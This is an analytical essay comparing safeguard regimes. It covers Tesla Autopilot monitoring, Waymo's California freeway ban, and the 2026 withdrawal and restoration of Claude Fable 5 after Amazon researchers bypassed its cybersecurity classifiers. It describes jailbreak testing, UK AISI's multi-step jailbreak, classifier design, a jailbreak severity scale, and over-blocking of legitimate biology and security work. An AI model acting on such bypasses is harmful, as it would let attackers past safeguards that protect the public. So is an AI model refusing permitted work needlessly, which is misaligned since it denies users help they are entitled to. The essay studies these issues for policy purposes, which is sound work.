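The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, describes a 2020 Tesla Model 3's warnings in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Autopilot then monitored the driver only through torque on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, the display showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could respond by doing that, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the car gave a series of stronger visual and audible alarms. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop, and Autopilot stayed off for the rest of the trip. This lockout is milder than an ignition interlock's, because the driver can still drive without the automation.

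### How drivers adapt to the warnings

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation while they drove this model for a month. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. At roughly half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently were not moving it enough. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

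Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. Around the time of each warning, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned when to nudge the wheel, which made them appear more compliant when judged by escalations alone. Interlock users also fail fewer tests over time, but a breath test measures alcohol, which is the danger itself, while a nudge shows only that the driver noticed a warning.

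The study was small and had no comparison group driving without warnings, so the drivers might have been even less attentive if the car had never alerted them. It also could not measure the effect on crashes.

In a companion study, researchers lent 29 volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose version had updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. The researchers had also started recruiting only frequent highway drivers, so this result does not show that the update failed.

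An earlier Volvo study, which IIHS describes in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found the same tendency. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

Camera monitoring may not prevent drivers from trusting the automation too much. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey in which 53 percent of regular users of Super Cruise, which watches the driver's face, were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The owners may have differed in other ways, but letting people take their hands off the wheel could also make them think the system needs little supervision.

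Some drivers have used products that imitate a hand on the wheel. In 2018, NHTSA told the seller of one such product to stop marketing it. Banning these products would not stop all evasion, because drivers in the Tesla study avoided supervising the car without buying anything.

### Ratings of the safeguards

IIHS created a rating for these safeguards, partly to push carmakers to improve them. To earn the top rating, a system must ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. It must also escalate its alerts and have an emergency procedure for drivers who do not respond.

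In the first IIHS results, published in March 2024, one of 14 systems was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Driver monitoring is essential for partial automation safety* (2025). Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says* reports that the best system, in a Lexus, was only marginal at monitoring the driver. Super Cruise and a version of ProPILOT Assist were marginal overall. Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving software were poor on five of seven criteria, though IIHS tested versions from before the company's December 2023 recall.

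In PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that in each category, at least one system did well. Carmakers could therefore fix the weaknesses with existing technology, in some cases through a software update. But a poor rating does not take a feature off the market. The ratings grade design, so a good rating would not by itself show that drivers crash less.

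### The Tesla recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot because of crashes into emergency vehicles at the roadside. By 2022, it had found that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash (Fortune, 2022). In the crashes with video, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

The agency then widened its review to 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 because data were missing, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the other 467, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. These frontal crashes killed 14 people. Another 145 cars ran off slippery roads, and in 111 cases the driver had accidentally turned off the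 automatic steering.

For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak check on attention with software that could do a lot of the driving. It also criticized Autopilot for resisting when a driver tried to adjust course by hand and then switching off its steering. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed.

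Because NHTSA studied only crashes, its figures cannot show how much Autopilot raised or lowered the risk. The data leave out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time, and unassisted drivers also hit things they should have seen. But the figures show that a driver could pass Tesla's test and still miss an obstacle that had been in view for several seconds.

Tesla recalled about two million cars on December 12, 2023, to update their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned on Autopilot, and made the attention requirements stricter near traffic controls off the highway. It also added an optional setting that made it more obvious when the automatic steering had turned off, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly forced Autopilot to shut down.

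By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Interlock programs have nothing comparable. A carmaker that can change the safeguard in every car at once avoids the installation problem, but it can weaken the safeguard just as quickly.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. By then, it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The optional setting was also off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could turn it off even while driving.

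Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The camera test supports that criticism, because it suggests a driver who covered the lens faced much the same warnings as before the recall. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because nobody can tell whether the crash rate rose or fell without knowing the mileage. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow that comparison, but does not appear to have announced a result.

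### International rules and the US position

In countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, sets the conditions for driver-control assistance systems. The driver stays fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system, according to the suppliers' association CLEPA. A first series of amendments took effect on September 26, 2025 (UNECE, 2025).

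Proposals from spring 2026 would relax the requirement to hold the wheel. One would let systems stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometers per hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A broader set of amendments, *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026), combines hands-off driving with stronger checks for driver disengagement and requires manufacturers to monitor and report how the systems perform in use.

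This exchange makes sense if cameras measure attention better than torque sensors do. The Tesla study shows that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. But a driver with free hands can more easily pick up a phone and may take longer to regain control. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but objected that hands-off driving, combined with maneuvers that the system starts itself, could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs).

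The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can examine the basis for that later. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with it in Austin (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). For Autopilot, the agency used its power over safety defects, so it had to build a case from crashes that had already happened. California requires permits for autonomous vehicles, but its DMV defines those vehicles as Levels 3 to 5, which excludes driver-supervised systems.

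In the US, the carmaker largely sets the monitoring condition and can change it. After the recall, Tesla altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation, but NHTSA's letter does not specify whether this made it stricter or looser. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that a new version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them, though texting at the wheel was still illegal in almost every state. To prevent this kind of loosening, a legislature would have to write the monitoring standard into law, as the UN regulation does.

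### Whether partial automation makes driving safer

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* calls partial automation a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. Partial automation may create new risks by letting the driver's attention wander.

Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but they are a poor guide to its safety. They usually count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, because Tesla's cars seldom send crash data otherwise. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. People also tend to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a lower rate with Autopilot on could reflect the roads rather than the software. A better test would activate the feature for a random half of new buyers and compare all crashes per car over several months. That would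 also count crashes from any extra driving people do because the feature makes long trips easier. Extra driving can mean more crashes, as in California's interlock pilot.

The case for the permission is weaker here than for interlocks, because a driver who loses Autopilot can still make every trip by driving manually. The right comparison is therefore with manual driving, and the benefit to weigh against any extra crashes is mostly comfort. Monitoring may well make partial automation safer, but that doesn't show it is safer than driving without automation.

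### Waymo and permission based on a record

Waymo's cars have no driver to monitor, so California has to judge them by how they perform. Waymo began offering freeway rides in the state in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* attributes the order to two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of similar problems, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, after making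 changes that the DMV now considers inadequate.

Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covers only California. Its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

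*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to Waymo, its robotaxis had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

Independent research supports this. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin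 it was 4 percent higher, based on a small sample.

These results are weak evidence about freeway safety, because Waymo ran no driverless freeway trips during the study period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in the car. Waymo's newer figures may include some freeway miles, but an average over all roads can hide a problem on one type of road. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes safety harder to judge, since many of the miles come from older versions.

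The DMV's order is therefore compatible with the company's good record. A low crash rate does not protect a road crew if the cars repeatedly fail to recognize closures. Waymo's cars also all run similar software, so one car's mistake is evidence about the others, unlike one human driver's mistake. But some passengers will now travel the same freeways with human drivers, and if Waymo is safer there too, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. A crash rate for freeways alone would help settle whether it does. Limiting the restriction to freeways at least keeps the service running where the evidence for it is best.

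The permit let California act within a week of the Burlingame incident and made Waymo responsible for proving that its cars are safe. NHTSA had to establish a defect in Autopilot first. The recall came a year and a half after the agency began its detailed analysis in June 2022, and drivers could use the feature throughout that time.

Judging an operator by its record requires a record that others can check. Federal rules require companies to report self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. California's 2026 rules broaden data reporting and tighten the safety criteria for permits, according to Sierra Daily News, but they apply only in that state.

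## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

Waymo's permit let California bar it from freeways, and the DMV told the company what it had to prove to return. Claude Fable 5 had no such permit. Its developer, Anthropic, had itself made strong safeguards the condition for its public release. Within days of that release in June 2026, Amazon researchers got past one of the safeguards. The US government responded with an export order, and Anthropic shut off the model for all users for more than two weeks.

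### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that this "large increase in capabilities" was why it had decided against a general release. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic hoped to offer the same abilities to all users later, if it could build safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

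Anthropic wrote this condition, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and decided when it had met the condition. That took less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It gave a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The public could therefore use Fable 5 only because of its safeguards.

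### How the safeguard works

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. For most users, the fallback is a milder penalty than an interlock's lockout, because they still get an answer.

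Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing advanced AI models. At first, users could not see when this safeguard was acting. The company later made it visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). It warned that users might see more false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by a classifier.

In July, Anthropic published a more detailed account of the cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four classes.

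| Class of request | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
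| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier that blocks doubtful requests will miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material that was probably harmless.

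Besides using the classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and searches past conversations for signs of misuse. For that search, it required all customers, including businesses, to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Some attacks consist of many requests that each look innocent, and Anthropic could not connect them if it deleted the data immediately. The stored conversations serve the same purpose as an interlock's data recorder, though they reveal far more about the user than breath tests do.

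### The tests before release

Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks in a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting flaws. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a whole class of harmful requests. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it doesn't rule them out. If testers find them at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a rate as high as one in about 330 hours. A model with many millions of users can attract far more than 330 hours of attacks. Anthropic wrote at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

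The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further than the bounty hunters. According to SC Media, the institute's testers developed a jailbreak in a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, they had extended it so that the model would take several malicious steps with software tools, but they did not get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time its testers needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

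Anthropic's other results are less informative about determined attackers. In one evaluation, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests and got no compliance, which is better evidence of resistance to old methods than to new ones.

Anthropic told the US government about the planned release several times, and the government raised no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a report carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested the model and approved its release.

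Interlock manufacturers know in advance how many errors a device may make and still pass. No one had set a comparable standard for Fable 5, so Anthropic could call the UK AISI result a success because the long attacks failed, while a stricter examiner could have called it a failure.

### The order of June 12

On the evening of June 11, Amazon gave administration officials its report on the bypass. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios.

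At 1 p.m. on June 12, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

The order came as an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export license. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to the models, even an employee in the United States. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for Americans as well.

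In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld, who described a copy. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions the legal theory, arguing that giving users a hosted model's outputs would clearly count as a release, but that the letter restricted the models themselves.

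Export law was a poor fit for the problem. If the classifiers could not stop dangerous requests, an American criminal could exploit that as easily as a foreign spy. The order also did not distinguish hacking from the model's many other uses. California could confine its order against Waymo to freeways and leave most of the service running. A comparable order against Anthropic might have required it to use Opus 4.8 for every request to look for software flaws until it had fixed the classifier. That would have disrupted a lot of ordinary programming, but lawyers, analysts and students could have kept using Fable 5.

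### Had the condition failed?

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. By his account, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when he refused. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

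Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be cause for recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. It expected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new advanced models. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit.

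Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

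The two sides used different baselines. Officials compared Fable 5 with the promise that its safeguards would hold. Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with the bypass to what they could already do with other models. Anthropic's comparison is better for deciding whether the public was in more danger, because blocking an answer in Fable 5 protects nobody if Opus 4.8 gives the same answer without a bypass.

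Anthropic's comparison, however, covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported, and a technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. To rule that out, a tester would have to apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos-class models can find and see whether Fable 5 found them. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability to find such vulnerabilities, but it does not describe a test of this kind. The government has not published its evidence. Nolan mentions a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it was unclear why they thought so.

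Officials could also argue that on June 12 nobody knew how far the technique reached, and that a pause of a few days would have done little harm compared with a serious cyberattack. That is a reasonable case for a brief suspension while both sides tested the technique. It would have been stronger if officials had told Anthropic what the threat was, but they would not describe the flaw, so the company could not investigate it. Anthropic had also disclosed at launch that UK AISI was making progress toward a universal jailbreak, which would be a much more serious failure than the one Amazon reported. It was therefore no surprise that some bypass existed, and officials had let the release go ahead.

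An earlier dispute makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. But one source familiar with the administration's thinking described the problem with Fable 5 as Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". Another suggested in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, the dispute might end with a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", a standard that a company can't test its product against.

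### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behavior in Amazon's report, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the order is harder to defend, but the only public account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

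Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after his department reassessed the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Fable 5 was back online on July 1. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an uneasy truce.

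The 99 percent figure measures only how well the new classifier handles one known technique, and attackers can change the technique. Similarly, an interlock built to reject air from a plastic bag could still accept air from a balloon. A better test would have been to give new testers a week to find variations, then compare their success against the old and new classifiers.

The repair that allowed the model to return also made it less useful to programmers. Anthropic had just argued that the reported behavior was routine defensive work, but its classifier now blocked that work and flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own evidence, the change did not weaken attackers.

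### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that governments and companies needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
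- Breadth is how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The reviewer adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the resulting level, for example when no quick repair is possible, but may not lower it.

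A jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can already do, so a dangerous jailbreak can become harmless without being fixed. Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

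By this standard, the bypass that Amazon found would presumably be rated CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right. That is a reason to be careful with the scale, since Anthropic drafted it just after losing a dispute over this point. The principle is still sound, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new does no extra harm.

Adding the scores together is a weaker part of the design, because the harm from a jailbreak is more like a product of the axes than a sum. A public, easy and broad technique that helps attackers only slightly could receive nearly the same total as one that turns novices into experts but that only its discoverer knows. Anthropic could ignore the first for a while, but the second might become a crisis on the day somebody posts it online.

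The draft also does not link any level to the loss of permission, which is the step that would have mattered most in June. Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it proposes no level at which it would withdraw a model or a government should be able to make it do so. In Florida's interlock program, by contrast, a set number of violations leads to mandatory treatment. For AI, a company might have to repair a low-level jailbreak by a deadline, block the affected subject entirely after a high-level one, and suspend the model after a critical one until an outside tester had confirmed the repair.

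A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an even stronger conflict of interest than an interlock vendor that chooses which violations to report. It could reduce the problem by letting CAISI or UK AISI score the same jailbreaks separately and by publishing both sets of scores.

### Who pays for false positives

Although the average was 5 percent, blocks were much more common on some tasks than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collects results from independent organizations that tried to test Fable 5 in June. Artificial Analysis found that when it tested Fable 5 on its general index, Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35 percent. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

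Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. It scored 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. A programmer or accountant might hardly notice the safeguards, but a biologist who paid for Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8.

Data retention excluded some users, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored its secret test questions for 30 days. The safeguard therefore made outside testing harder, though such testing is one of the few checks on a developer's claims. In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative for businesses that it says protects customers as well as keeping no data would, while still letting the company act against misuse (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and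 safeguards* (2026)).

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the trade. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the model without the safeguards, so users would have gotten Opus 4.8 for all their requests instead of 5 percent of them. That is the right baseline for most users, but the argument gets weaker as time passes. Once a competitor sells a model of similar ability with fewer false positives, people whose work the classifiers block will switch to it, and Anthropic's safeguards will no longer cover them. Models with open weights make switching even easier.

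### Alcohol can be measured, intent cannot

Breath alcohol tracks blood alcohol, so an interlock measures the danger directly. A classifier's only evidence is the conversation. As Anthropic acknowledges, a security professional and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and they differ in who they are and whether they have permission to attack the system. Biology poses the same difficulty because legitimate research can involve toxins. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

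A better classifier cannot fully solve this, because when the same words can come from an honest or a dishonest user, it must either block both or allow both. Anthropic could reduce false positives only by learning more about the user, which is why it has trusted access programs.

The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 comes from someone planning serious harm, and the classifiers catch every such session but intervene in 5 percent of all sessions. Then 499 of every 500 interventions would affect a harmless user. By contrast, an interlock that meets the federal specifications should not lock out a driver whose breath is free of alcohol. Its few errors also inconvenience people with a drunk-driving conviction, while a classifier's errors affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

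Jailbreaks also spread more easily than ways of cheating an interlock. A driver who gets a sober friend to blow into the interlock starts one car once, and the next driver must find another friend. A jailbreak is a piece of text, or a program that writes such text, and whoever finds it can share it with thousands of people within minutes. A low average rate of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because one person's success after 1,000 hours of failure could help everyone else.

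Repairs spread just as fast, because Anthropic, like Tesla, can update the safeguard for every user at once. Low installation is therefore not a problem for Fable 5, but Anthropic needs to hear about a new jailbreak before many attackers do. It has opened a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks, and it plans to monitor the reports around the clock.

Sanctions are harder to target for AI models than for interlocks. An interlock program can punish the one driver who cheats. Anthropic can close an abuser's account, but the June order withdrew the model from all users after a single team of testers had found a bypass. There is some logic in that, because all users share the same classifier and therefore any flaw in it. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about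 their models.

### Looser safeguards, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has relaxed the safeguards in steps since the summer. In July it released Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, except that users could ask the new model to find vulnerabilities in source code. On August 7 it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in Anthropic's testing, with most of the reduction in everyday health questions and educational use. Requests involving professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

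Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, then passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second AI model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this system partly on attacks generated by its own automated testers. The company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

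Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocks the writing of exploits. It also blocks vulnerability searches in compiled (machine-readable) programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. But much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June was an ordinary feature less than three months later. This supports Anthropic's view that most of the reported behavior was harmless. It also means that the classifier's boundary in June was a poor guide to danger, so crossing it was weak evidence that the safeguard had failed at its real purpose.

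Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it repeats that it can offer the model to all users because of the safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early testing showed about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Combined with the August reduction, the 40 percent drop would leave biology blocks at roughly a tenth of their launch level, although Anthropic may have measured the two changes on different traffic.

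Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. That may well be true, since a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from harmful requests can block fewer requests without missing more harmful ones. But users who see that blocks have become rarer can't tell whether attackers now succeed more often. A company under pressure from frustrated customers could reduce blocks by tolerating more risk, and the published figure would look the same. An outside laboratory could tell the difference by running the same attacks against both versions, with the same time and budget, and could publish the success rates next to the block rates.

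## Trusted access: who may use AI models with safeguards lifted

Trusted access schemes check the user first, because a security professional and a criminal may type the same request. Anthropic and OpenAI give approved users models that refuse less, and in return they ask for proof of identity, a legitimate purpose and consent to some monitoring. Maryland's physicians also vetted drivers before the interlock trials, but many of those who passed then had to use the device. Trusted access largely replaces the model's safeguards with vetting.

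Vetting can reduce risk just by making the group of users smaller. Suppose, as an invented example, that one user in 10,000 is planning a serious attack. A model with 100 million users would then have 10,000 attackers, while a scheme with 5,000 users would have 0.5 on average. Attackers have more reason than most people to apply, so they might be 20 times as common among 5,000 applicants, which would make ten. If the checks caught nine in ten, about one would get in. That attacker would have a much more dangerous tool, so the harm would fall by less than the number of attackers.

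### Anthropic's programs

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Most were US companies (The Manila Times, *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*, 2026). On June 2, the company added about 150 organizations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

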